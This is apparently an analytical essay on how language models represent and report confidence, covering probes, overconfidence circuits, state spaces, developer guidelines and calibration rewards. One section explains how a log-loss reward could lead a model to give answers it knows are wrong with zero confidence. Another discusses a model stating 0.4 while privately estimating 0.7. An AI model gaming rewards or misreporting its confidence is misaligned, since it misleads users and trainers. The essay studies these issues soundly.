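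These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Miao and Ungar, whose models predicted whether they would solve a problem they hadn't attempted, while Gemma rated an answer already in the prompt. Gemma is also much larger than those models, and its ratings distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well (0.71). Finding where confidence is held inside a model doesn't show whether the evidence justifies that confidence.

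### Circuits that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make it overconfident. They had two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, answer questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

The researchers replaced each of the model's wrong answers in a conversation with the right one and left everything else unchanged. The model's confidence sometimes rose, sometimes barely changed, and sometimes fell sharply. The researchers focused on cases where the model had been confident in the wrong answer and became much less confident when it was replaced with the right one. Comparing the two versions let them estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the excess confidence.

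Removing a small circuit, made up of the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections in each model, eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high confidence ratings over low ones. The components that mattered most were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions. In further tests, the circuit responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was right.

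Zhao's team then intervened on the ten most important components in each model. One method replaced their activations with an average from the conversations containing the right answers. The other, steering, subtracted part of the difference between the two versions. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions.

| Intervention | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
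| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Replacement with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Both methods greatly reduce calibration error, but the best-calibrated settings don't have the best Brier scores. Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts calibration error by two-thirds but worsens the Brier score. Under Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, this almost certainly means resolution fell, so the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

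The interventions helped less on multiple-choice questions, where the best settings reduced calibration error by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. The larger Qwen2.5-7B had a similar circuit, and steering reduced its calibration error on the factual questions from 0.647 to 0.068. Nobody knows whether the largest current models have such a circuit.

### What probes can get wrong

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from the token after the line break with a probe, but changing that token's activations had no effect on the model's rating. Their interventions are therefore better evidence of what the network uses than the probes alone.

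A probe may also detect something other than the property it was trained to detect. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two earlier methods for reading beliefs from activations, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Burns and colleagues. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. The tests used LLaMA 30b, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) say in *Truth is Universal* that classifiers trained on affirmative statements did not generalise to negated ones.

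Suppose the training examples include "Paris is in France" as a true statement and "Paris is in Japan" as a false one. A probe could separate them by detecting that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. It would look accurate on statements like these, but it would also give "Paris is not in France" a high score, because the same two words are there.

Later probes handle these cases much better. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy in distinguishing simple true and false statements, and 95% in detecting more complex lies. So the negation failure was a weakness of particular probes and doesn't prove that activations lack information about truth. But a probe can sort statements into true and false without measuring degrees of belief, so it could classify every statement about cities correctly and still give meaningless numbers for claims that nobody can settle.

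### Coherence among probe readings

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to study how a model's beliefs relate to one another. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Their probe gives each statement a probability of being "true", "false" or "neither". The "neither" examples are statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

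The researchers call a belief stable if the model would keep it after accepting other claims that it doesn't reject. A model might strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the first belief fragile. To measure stability, they ran a second probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is the belief and x is another claim. The stability score is the share of these sentences for which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold.

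The probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" are read separately, so they may be inconsistent. Under the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is "neither" if x is false, and otherwise has the same status as P. This places four constraints on the probabilities.

| Constraint on "Given x, P" | Reason |
|---|---|
| Its probability of "true" is at most P's | It can be true only if P is true |
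| Its probability of "false" is at most P's | It can be false only if P is false |
| Its probability of "neither" is at least the probability that x is false | A false x always makes it "neither" |
| Its probability of "neither" is at most P's plus the probability that x is false | It has no other way to be "neither" |

In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four constraints. This result is less damning than it sounds, because the constraints are very tight. Suppose P has probabilities of 0.90 for "true", 0.06 for "false" and 0.04 for "neither", and x has a 0.02 probability of being false. Since the three probabilities for "Given x, P" must add up to 1, the one for "true" has to lie between 0.88 and 0.90. If x has no chance of being false, all three must match P's exactly. Two separately trained probes would almost never agree that closely.

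The constraints also differ from the usual rules for conditional probability. Learning that Oslo is the capital of Norway should raise the probability that the city is in Norway, but the first constraint forbids any increase for the conditional sentence. A probe that tracked ordinary conditional probabilities perfectly would therefore fail this test too.

The distance from coherence is more informative. Dies and colleagues measured how much they would have to adjust each set of nine probabilities to satisfy the constraints. The median root-mean-square adjustment per probability was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. The readings are therefore roughly coherent, but less so for subjects where the model's knowledge is more specialised or the claims more ambiguous.

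Some evidence suggests that stability also affects behaviour. One experiment paired more stable beliefs with less stable ones of similar probability, then challenged the model three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced". The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The result was clearly distinguishable from chance in only 11 of these, and the effects were small.

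### A signal tied to an answer

Dies and colleagues warn against treating their probe's outputs as a model's unique underlying credences. Stability scores varied with the probe and with the way conditional probability was estimated. In one method, even changing "x and P" to "P and x" changed the estimates, although the two sentences are true in exactly the same cases.

That is a reason to doubt that the probes are reading from a stored table of sentences with credences. Such a table would have an entry for each claim before anyone asked about it, and the entry wouldn't depend on the wording. In all these experiments, researchers had to give the model some text before they could measure anything. The best evidence, from the swaps at the line break, suggests that the model forms a signal about a particular answer in a particular conversation as it processes that answer, then uses the signal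 when it states a number.

A probe trained on statements about cities and medicines would also assign probabilities to "true", "false" and "neither" for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even". But it learned "neither" from sentences with invented names, and every word in the sentence about the stars is familiar. If it gave "true" a high probability, we couldn't tell whether the model held a belief about the stars or the sentence only resembled the probe's true training examples.

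## Whether a state space can be assigned to a model

The maximum-entropy norm can assign probabilities only when given a list of possibilities. For a die, the list is its six faces. If a model's confidence is a signal that forms around a particular answer as the model processes it, there is no such list, and someone has to add one.

The choice of list affects the probabilities even in a simple case. A plan before a town council may pass, fail or have its vote postponed, and the only evidence gives postponement a probability of 0.2. The norm divides the remaining 0.8 equally between passing and failing, so passing gets 0.4. But the plan can fail because a majority votes against it or because too few members turn up for a valid vote. If the list counts these separately, three possibilities share the 0.8 and passing gets 0.267.

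Splitting a possibility doesn't always change the probability of passing. If we divide postponement into "until next week" and "until next month", passing keeps its 0.4, because the evidence fixes the total for postponement. If we divide both passing and failing into two kinds, passing returns to 0.4. With m ways to pass and k ways to fail, the probability of passing is 0.8 × m/(m + k). By choosing m and k, we can bring this as close as we like to 0 or 0.8, the only limits set by the evidence.

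If a model had definite credences in definite possibilities, we could assign a state space to that model. The question is then whether models have credences and, if they do, which possibilities those credences are about.

### Whether models have credences at all

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who call a model 75% confident generally mean it literally. These researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and capitals, not just about which token comes next, which suggests they aren't using shorthand for token probabilities. Many also say they want honest models, and worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own to be honest about, which suggests they don't mean just any useful number they can get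 out of the model.

Keeling and Street are more cautious about whether such credences exist, which they consider plausible but not settled by the evidence. The best argument for credences is that they would explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated environment with text commands and then describing it, but statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Probes show that activations carry information about which statements are true, but a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even if a model has belief-like states, they might not come in degrees, in which case they wouldn't be credences.

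Keeling and Street also claim that the usual measurements might be wrong even if models have credences. Sampling frequencies, for example, depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The network computes a score x for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(x/T), where T is the temperature. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the first gets 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.55 at a temperature of 2. The user picks the temperature, but the model's credence presumably doesn't depend on it. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but point out that nobody has explained why frequencies at that temperature should match credences.

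Later experiments on Gemma make it somewhat more plausible that a model has credences. They found an internal signal that helps cause the confidence the model states, which is part of what a credence should do. But the signal concerned an answer already in the conversation, and the experiments didn't test whether the model has a similar signal for each alternative answer.

### Building a credence from "yes" and "no"

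Keeling and Street consider several rules for turning token probabilities into credences. Suppose someone asks a model whether a plan will pass, and the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other affirmations such as "sure", 0.20 to all denials together, 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant text.

| Rule for the credence that the plan will pass | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.50 |
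| Total probability of all affirmations | 0.60 |
| Affirmations divided by affirmations plus denials | 0.75 |

The first rule leaves out other ways of agreeing. The second counts irrelevant text against the claim. The third avoids both problems, but Keeling and Street reject it because it discards "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a 0.12 probability of writing "probably" with a 0.50 probability of writing "yes". They also object that rewording the question can change all the numbers, and the rule doesn't specify which wording to use.

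Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use the third rule as their definition of credence in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025). They fix the wording as "Is it the case that p?" and deliberately leave out phrases like "I am quite sure that p". In their view, such a phrase combines agreement with a comment on the speaker's own confidence, and whether the comment matches the credence is a separate question. This is reasonable for "I am quite sure", but it works less well for "probably", which doesn't contain a plain "yes" that we could separate from the comment.

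A definition of credence is of little use if the model has no beliefs. Hofweber's team argues that a false belief is defective, whereas imagining something false is not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed when they help it predict, even if they represent the world wrongly, so they aren't beliefs. Fine-tuning a model to be truthful can make truth an additional standard for its states, and the model then ought to be coherent too. The researchers acknowledge a gap in this argument, since human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

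Even if we accept all of this, it doesn't produce a state space. The definition assigns a credence to one claim at a time, and Hofweber and colleagues explicitly leave out any link between a claim and its negation. By their definition, a model can have a credence of 0.5 that the plan will pass, 0.5 that it will fail and 0.2 that the council will postpone the vote. These add up to 1.2, so they aren't a distribution over the three outcomes. To apply the norm, we would have to settle on these three outcomes, and the definition gives no reason to choose them over the list with two kinds of failure.

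The norm also requires a model to have evidence, and Hofweber's team doubts that current language models have any in the relevant sense, because they don't perceive the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) replies to a related objection by citing experiments in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as a Bayesian would. If a statement in the prompt changes a model's answers in this way, it seems fair to call it evidence, at least for the length of the conversation.

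### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network. They propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It should be mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey the laws of logic or probability, stay the same when the wording changes, and extend to combinations of claims.
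- **Uniformity.** The same representation should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when deciding what to write.

They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test. This is a significant loss for the maximum-entropy norm, which is a claim about what is reasonable when nobody can check the answer. They do suggest adding claims such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" to the tests, as a kind of calibration requirement. This would detect a model that is certain about the stars, but it wouldn't show which possibilities the model represents.

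The coherence criterion comes closer to supplying a list. Suppose a model has credences in a finite collection of claims, and the collection includes every claim we can form from its members with "not", "and" and "or". The most specific claims in the collection that aren't contradictions then form a state space. For the vote, the collection might contain eight claims: the three outcomes, the three ways of joining two of them with "or", the claim that one of the three will happen, and a contradiction. The three outcomes would then be the states.

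In ordinary language, claims can always be divided into more specific ones. "The plan fails" can be divided into failing by one vote, by two votes and so on, and each of these can be divided again by who voted which way. A representation that handled all such combinations perfectly would have no most specific claims to use as states. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that researchers should look beyond sentences and study "how the model itself represents possibility".

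### Beliefs as sentences and beliefs as maps

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about people's beliefs. According to Jerry Fodor, someone who believes that the plan will pass has something like a sentence with that meaning in their head. David Lewis, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, argued that a person's beliefs are more like a map, which doesn't contain a definite number of sentences. If a map puts Oslo north of Copenhagen and Copenhagen north of Berlin, it also puts Oslo north of Berlin, though nobody added this as a separate fact.

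Robert Stalnaker also rejects the idea that belief needs inner sentences. In a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote, he says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. He represents the content of a belief by the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On this view, a person can distinguish two possibilities without having an inner sentence for either.

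If beliefs are sentences, we could form a state space from every consistent combination of the sentences a model stores. If beliefs are maps, the space depends on how much detail the maps show. A map that marks a lake but not its depth doesn't distinguish a shallow lake from a deep one. Credences are harder to represent with maps, because a single map shows the world in only one way. To represent a 0.4 probability of passing, we need several maps with weights, and we could use the norm to set those weights once we knew which maps to include.

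The evidence on language models is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study of Llama 2 in which the activations for place names could be arranged to match real geography closely, and another in which text-only models arranged colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours. These results favour the view that models have maps. But they also mention the "reversal curse", where a model that handles "A is B" fails on "B is A". A map that showed one would also show the other, so this failure suggests something more like a list of sentences. They also cite a study where models did well on standard tests although their internal models, including some of city streets, were less coherent than the test results suggested.

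Contradictory beliefs can't all belong to one consistent system. Lewis and Stalnaker both proposed that a person who holds them has several separate systems of belief and uses different ones in different situations. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar possibility for language models, whose answers can change a lot with the prompt. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs. This would explain why a model can be coherent within one conversation but contradict what it said there in the next. It would also mean that the model has a separate state space for each conversation.

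### Four places to find the possibilities

A state space can be built from the sentences of a finite language, which is closest to Williamson's approach. With the sentences "the plan passes" and "the council postpones the vote", which can't both be true, there are three consistent combinations, and passing gets a probability of 0.4. Adding the unrelated sentence "it rains that day" doesn't change this. Adding "enough members attend" lowers it to 0.267, because a plan can't pass without a valid vote, so passing has one combination and failing has two.

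An extra hurdle is some reason to expect failure, so a defender can attribute the drop to new information, as with the book's colours, but the size of the drop comes entirely from counting combinations. Williamson's defence, that languages evolve to describe the world efficiently, is also weaker for a language model. A model reads English, Norwegian, chess notation and computer code, so it has no single finite language to take the list from.

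Matta and colleagues use credences over complete states of the world as a standard of comparison, which they call a "normative reference object". A question divides these states according to which answer is correct in each, and answers with the same meaning count as one answer. Every question divides the same set of states, so the probabilities for related questions must come from a single distribution.

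Unlike their tests, the norm requires a list of the states of the world. Applying it separately to the answers for each question would bring back Keynes's contradiction. The division into answers isn't always clear either. Matta and colleagues assume that exactly one class of answers is correct in each state. But if too few members attend, "it fails" and "it fails because too few members attend" are both correct, even though they differ in meaning. To get a proper partition, we have to either merge the two answers, which gives passing a probability of 0.4, or replace "it fails" with "it fails for some other reason", which gives it 0.267.

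A model's state space could come from the question someone is trying to answer. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of decisions on states of the world, but he didn't expect anyone to consider the whole world at once. In his best-known example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth. This decision requires only two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. Savage called such a simplified picture a small world. For the council vote, the small world might contain passing, failing and postponement, because those are the outcomes the user asked about.

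Savage admitted that he couldn't fully explain how people choose their small worlds or what justifies the choice. This is less of a problem for his theory than for the maximum-entropy norm. As Keeling and Street explain, Savage derives a person's credences from their preferences among acts, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. Someone who divides "rotten" into two kinds of rottenness can keep the same credence in "good", since their willingness to bet on a good egg needn't change. Under the norm, the division alone lowers the probability that the egg is good from 1/2 to 1/3.

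The most direct approach is to look for a state space inside the model. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports the best example so far. The researchers trained networks on text from artificial processes whose hidden states determine how likely each token is. Someone who sees only the tokens has to infer the state. Suppose a process starts in one of two equally likely states and stays there. It produces "a" 90% of the time in the first state and 30% of the time in the second. After one "a", the probability assigned to the first state should be 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

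One of the processes in the study has three hidden states, so any set of credences in them can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The ideal credences after different sequences of tokens form a fractal. The researchers found a linear map from the network's activations to points in the triangle that closely reproduced this fractal, although the network had been trained only to predict tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein interpret the activations as, in effect, the network's credences about the hidden state.

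This comes close to what the norm needs, but the researchers already knew the three states because they had created the process, and they fitted the linear map to credences they had calculated themselves. Nobody has a list of states for the processes that generate newspaper articles about council votes. Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing the activations changed the moves it predicted. This work has the same limitation, because the researchers knew from the start that there was a board.

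Prediction also can't always determine how many hidden states there are. If we replace one state with two copies that behave identically, the process produces the same text, so the training data can't distinguish the two versions. Merging states whose differences don't affect later text would remove some of this arbitrariness, but it wouldn't give a simple list of states for the vote. An article about a council that rejected a plan reads differently from one about a council where too few members turned up, so these two kinds of failure would remain separate, along with many finer distinctions.

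Finding the model's own state space may also make the maximum-entropy norm less useful. Suppose a process spends 80% of its time in one of three states. An ideal predictor that hasn't yet seen any tokens gives that state a probability of 0.8, but the norm, applied to the three states without further evidence, gives it 1/3. A network that represents possibilities as this predictor does has already learned probabilities for them from its training data, and replacing those with equal ones would discard information.

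### Why a cleverer rule won't remove the choice

A method is representation independent if it gives the same answers when we describe the same situation with a different list of possibilities, as long as the new description preserves the logical relations among the original claims. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (2004), Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proved that any such method that also ignores irrelevant information can conclude essentially nothing beyond what the evidence logically implies, so it generally can't give a definite probability unless the evidence already implies one.

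For the vote, the evidence implies only that the probability of passing is between 0 and 0.8. A method that always respects representation independence can't narrow that range. The maximum-entropy norm gives a single number because it treats one way of dividing the possibilities as special, and any other method that goes beyond the evidence has to do something similar. So representation dependence is a weak reason to prefer a rival rule that also gives definite numbers. It's a better argument for imprecise probability, which can report the range.

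Halpern and Koller also show that representation independence conflicts with even a weak default assumption that claims are independent. A forecaster that treats two unrelated drug trials as independent by default therefore has to give up some representation independence. Their compromise is to choose in advance which changes of description should not affect the answer. For example, we might require the answer to stay the same when we add the weather to the description of the vote, but allow it to change when we distinguish two kinds of failure. Someone still has to decide which changes should matter, but the decision is explicit.

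### Applying the norm only to the report

A defender of the norm can reply that it governs the probability the model states and was never meant to describe the model's internal state. On this version, the user's message supplies the possibilities, and the norm can be made precise. The model collects the claims in the question and the stated evidence, and uses the smallest list of possibilities that can express them all.

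Suppose a user writes that there is a 0.2 chance of postponement and asks how likely the plan is to pass. The list of outcomes needs at least "passes", "postponed" and "neither", because "passes" and "doesn't pass" alone can't express the evidence about postponement. The model splits the remaining 0.8 equally between "passes" and "neither", so it states 0.4. The table shows what happens if the user also mentions other possibilities without saying how likely they are.

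| What else the message mentions | Stated probability of passing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| Rain on the day of the vote | 0.4 |
| Failing because too few members attend | 0.267 |
| Failing because too few members attend, and passing by a single vote | 0.4 |

This version of the norm gives a definite answer for a message once we agree on which claims it contains. It doesn't require models to have credences, and outsiders don't need to examine activations to check whether a model follows it. The worst-case argument for the norm also still holds, because it concerns reports and the outcomes used to score them.

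But the user's wording now affects the answer even when it contains no real evidence. Mentioning poor attendance lowers the probability of passing by a third, although everyone already knows that attendance can be poor. If the user mentions it in a follow-up question, the model could avoid contradicting itself by keeping passing at 0.4 and dividing the 0.4 for failing between the two kinds of failure. But a user who mentions attendance at the start of a new chat would get 0.267 for passing, and a bettor could profit from the difference between the two chats.

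Assigning probabilities also requires deciding how much of the model's background knowledge counts as understanding the message. The model needs some knowledge from training even to recognise that a plan can't both pass and fail. Suppose a message mentions that enough members might attend. The plan's probability of passing is 0.267 if the model applies the rule that a valid vote requires enough members to attend, and 0.4 if it doesn't, because attendance is then irrelevant. The norm doesn't specify whether this rule is part of the meaning of "valid vote" or a fact about councils.

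Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that a credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports a claim. A model's "0.4" could likewise be a statement about how strongly the message supports passing, whatever happens inside the network. This view requires evidence to support claims to a definite degree. Lennertz asks how probable rain in Rome on 1 January of the year 0 is, given our evidence, and is only moderately optimistic that there are objective facts of this kind.

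The main objection that Lennertz considers also applies to models. In the example, Amy learns from a mathematician that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Her evidence settles the question, because the claim is either provably true or provably false, but she can't tell which. It seems reasonable for her to have a credence of about 0.5 that the package has arrived, even though she knows that her evidence supports this either completely or not at all.

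Suppose that, according to the prompt, the plan will pass if and only if a certain far-off digit of pi is even. Only one value of the digit is mathematically possible, so if the list contains only real possibilities, the norm gives 0 or 1. A model that can't calculate the digit should instead assign a probability of about 0.5. To get that answer from the norm, we have to include on the list a mathematically impossible case that the model can't rule out. The list then depends on what the model can calculate as well as on the prompt.

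Lennertz's solution is to distinguish believing something from accepting it. To accept something is to rely on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth. Amy can accept a probability of 0.5 when deciding whether to wait at home, without believing that her evidence supports delivery to exactly that degree. A model could likewise offer its 0.5 as a number for the user to work with.

Separating the report from the model's internal state creates an honesty problem. Suppose a model has read about many similar councils and has an internal estimate of 0.7 that the plan will pass. If it states 0.4 because the user's message mentions only postponement, then by its own estimate its expected Brier score is worse by (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09. The user also doesn't learn that the model's own estimate is 0.7. The model can avoid misleading a human reader by writing "going only by what you've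 told me, 0.4", but a program that extracts only the number would lose that qualification.

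## What models are trained and told to report when evidence is thin

A developer could instruct a model to state 0.4 for the council plan because of what the user's message contains, even when the model's own estimate is 0.7. Two leading developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, so readers can check whether either gives this instruction.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

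Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to rest on evidence and sound reasoning, and it wants Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A model can meet the second requirement without meeting the first. For example, if it has a credence of 0.95 that the number of stars is even and states 0.95, it conveys its confidence accurately, but nothing supports that credence. Stating 0.5 while keeping the 0.95 credence would misrepresent its confidence. To meet both requirements, the model needs a credence that the evidence supports, and Anthropic doesn't specify what that is when there is almost no evidence.

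Anthropic also objects to deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone. "It may pass or it may not" would be such an answer if the model had an estimate and withheld it. If the model has no estimate, Anthropic asks it to say so.

Anthropic also allows Claude to answer within a framework if the context makes clear what the framework takes for granted. For example, if a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. "Going only by what you've told me, 0.4" looks like such an answer. 0.4 alone doesn't, because most users would take it for the model's own estimate, and Anthropic rules out misleading implications even when the words are technically true.

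The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives more detailed advice. It says a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would be serious. By default the model should use ordinary language, and give percentages only if the user or developer requests them. It can write "I think" or "it might be" when it has a leading guess that could easily be wrong, and "I don't know" when it has no leading guess. Probabilities of 0.4 for passing and 0.4 for failing leave no leading guess, so a model that followed the maximum-entropy norm and then OpenAI's default would write "I don't know".

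OpenAI also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But the ranking doesn't help a model choose between 40% and 60% when a user asks for a percentage, because a probability of 40% for a claim is neither right nor wrong.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty gives a default probability for models to report when the evidence runs out. This fits Anthropic's general preference for good judgment over strict rules. OpenAI has revised its document since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's summary of the changes doesn't mention a default probability either.

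Both documents describe aims, and both companies admit that their models don't always meet them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely models follow OpenAI's document. How a model behaves when evidence is thin also depends on what its training rewarded.

### Rewarding the number as well as the answer

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing, and the model earns the same whatever confidence it states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training harms calibration. The alternative it proposes, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, write an answer and then state a confidence q. The reward is

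c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Averaging the two cases gives an expected reward of

p² − (p − q)².

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model should also give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 0.6 and 0.20 when it states 1.

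The table shows the reward for each of OpenAI's five outcomes, using 0.6 for a hedged answer and counting a reply without an answer as wrong with a confidence of 0.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, confidence 1 | 1 |
| Right, confidence 0.6 | 0.84 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.6 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, confidence 1 | −1 |

The order is the same as OpenAI's, but the reward and the default wording still conflict. If a guess has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, its average reward is p², while "I don't know" gets zero. A model whose best guess has a 5% chance of being right therefore gets 0.0025 on average for giving it with a confidence of 0.05. Because RLCR slightly favours a low-confidence guess over no answer, a developer who wants the model to abstain has to reward that separately.

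The logarithmic loss is also proper, but it works badly here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that because this loss has no upper limit, a model could reduce its penalty by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. If the logarithmic loss replaces the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p minus the entropy of p. At p = 0.5 this is 0.50 − 0.69, or −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, earns 0. When its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would therefore do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report a confidence of 0.

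The guide credits the Brier score's limited range with preventing this, but the weight on the penalty also matters. If the Brier term counted double, the expected reward for an honest answer would be p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On hard questions, nonsense would then again earn a higher expected reward than an honest answer. With the logarithmic loss, reducing the weight shrinks the problem but never removes it, because entropy rises so steeply near zero that some unlikely answers always have a negative expected reward.

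Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration. They also found the model's stated confidences useful as weights when combining several answers to the same question. If a model answers "Lyon" once with a confidence of 0.9 and "Paris" twice with 0.3 each time, a weighted vote picks Lyon even though Paris appears more often.

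That may not hold for every model. Wang's team trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

Developers can apply the same penalty without reinforcement learning. If w₀, w₁, …, w₁₀₀ are the model's token probabilities for writing 0%, 1%, …, 100%, developers can train the network to reduce the sum of wₖ(k/100 − c)² directly. For answers that are right with probability p, the average sum is lowest when all the token probability is on the percentage nearest to p. Training on the whole sum removes the noise from sampling one number at a time, but a model that almost never states low percentages will still be slow to learn to use them, as Wang's team found with reinforcement learning.

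### Separating the reasoning from the conclusion

*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward, correctness minus a Brier penalty, but has the model state two confidences, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. The aim is to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

Separating confidence in the reasoning from confidence in the outcome is useful when evidence is sparse. In the vote example, a model can be almost certain that 0.8 divided by 2 is 0.4 and still have very little idea whether the plan will pass. If it states a single number, its confidence in the arithmetic could influence the confidence it reports in the outcome. Training can check confidence in the outcome against what happened. It's less clear how to check confidence in the reasoning, since sound reasoning from thin evidence often leads to a wrong answer.

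*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for correctness may have the side effect of making a model put much of its probability on a single output. Suppose three answers have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being right. A model that always gives the first answer gets an average reward of 0.4. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its chance of being right gets 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Training therefore pushes the sampling frequency of the first answer towards 1, although its chance of being right is still only 0.4.

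RLCR has the same effect on sampling frequencies because it also rewards the most likely answer most. But the model can still state a probability of 0.4 while giving that answer every time, so a researcher who estimated confidence from repeated samples would conclude that the model was certain. After this kind of training, the stated probability may be the better guide, although sampling was more informative for many of the models tested earlier.

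RLCR is also limited because it trains a model to give only one answer and one confidence, which leaves the rest of the probability unassigned. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* proposes reinforcement learning for reasoning about whole distributions. That would suit the council vote, where a user may need to know how the remaining 0.6 is divided between failure and postponement.

### Base rates and even odds

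When a model knows almost nothing about a claim, training with a proper score doesn't teach it to state 0.5. Suppose the training questions include 1,000 claims that the model can't tell apart, and 300 of them are true. The model can do no better than state one number q for all of them, and its average Brier score is

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q².

If 30% of a set of claims are true and a model assigns each one probability q, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, reaches its minimum of 0.21 at q = 0.3. The maximum-entropy norm would have the model state 0.5, which gives 0.25. A model that follows this norm is therefore worse calibrated on these claims and scores worse than one that has learned the base rate, the share of claims that are true.

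The advantage lasts only while users ask about similar claims. If 60% of their claims are true, stating 0.3 gives a worse average score (0.33) than stating 0.5 (0.25). The learned 0.3 does better only when fewer than 40% of the claims are true. A model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 wherever it is used. This is the practical version of the worst-case argument for the norm. A developer who knows what users will ask should prefer the base rate, but one who doesn't has some reason to prefer 0.5.

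The base rate also depends on how the developer made the questions. Many training sets need false claims as well as true ones, and an easy way to produce them is to replace the right answer with a wrong one. Half the claims are true if there is one wrong answer for each right one, but only a quarter are if there are three, and a model that can't tell the true claims from the false ones will then learn to state 0.25. The maximum-entropy norm gives the same figure for a list of four options. So a proper score doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a partition, because the developer makes that choice when writing the questions, possibly without noticing.

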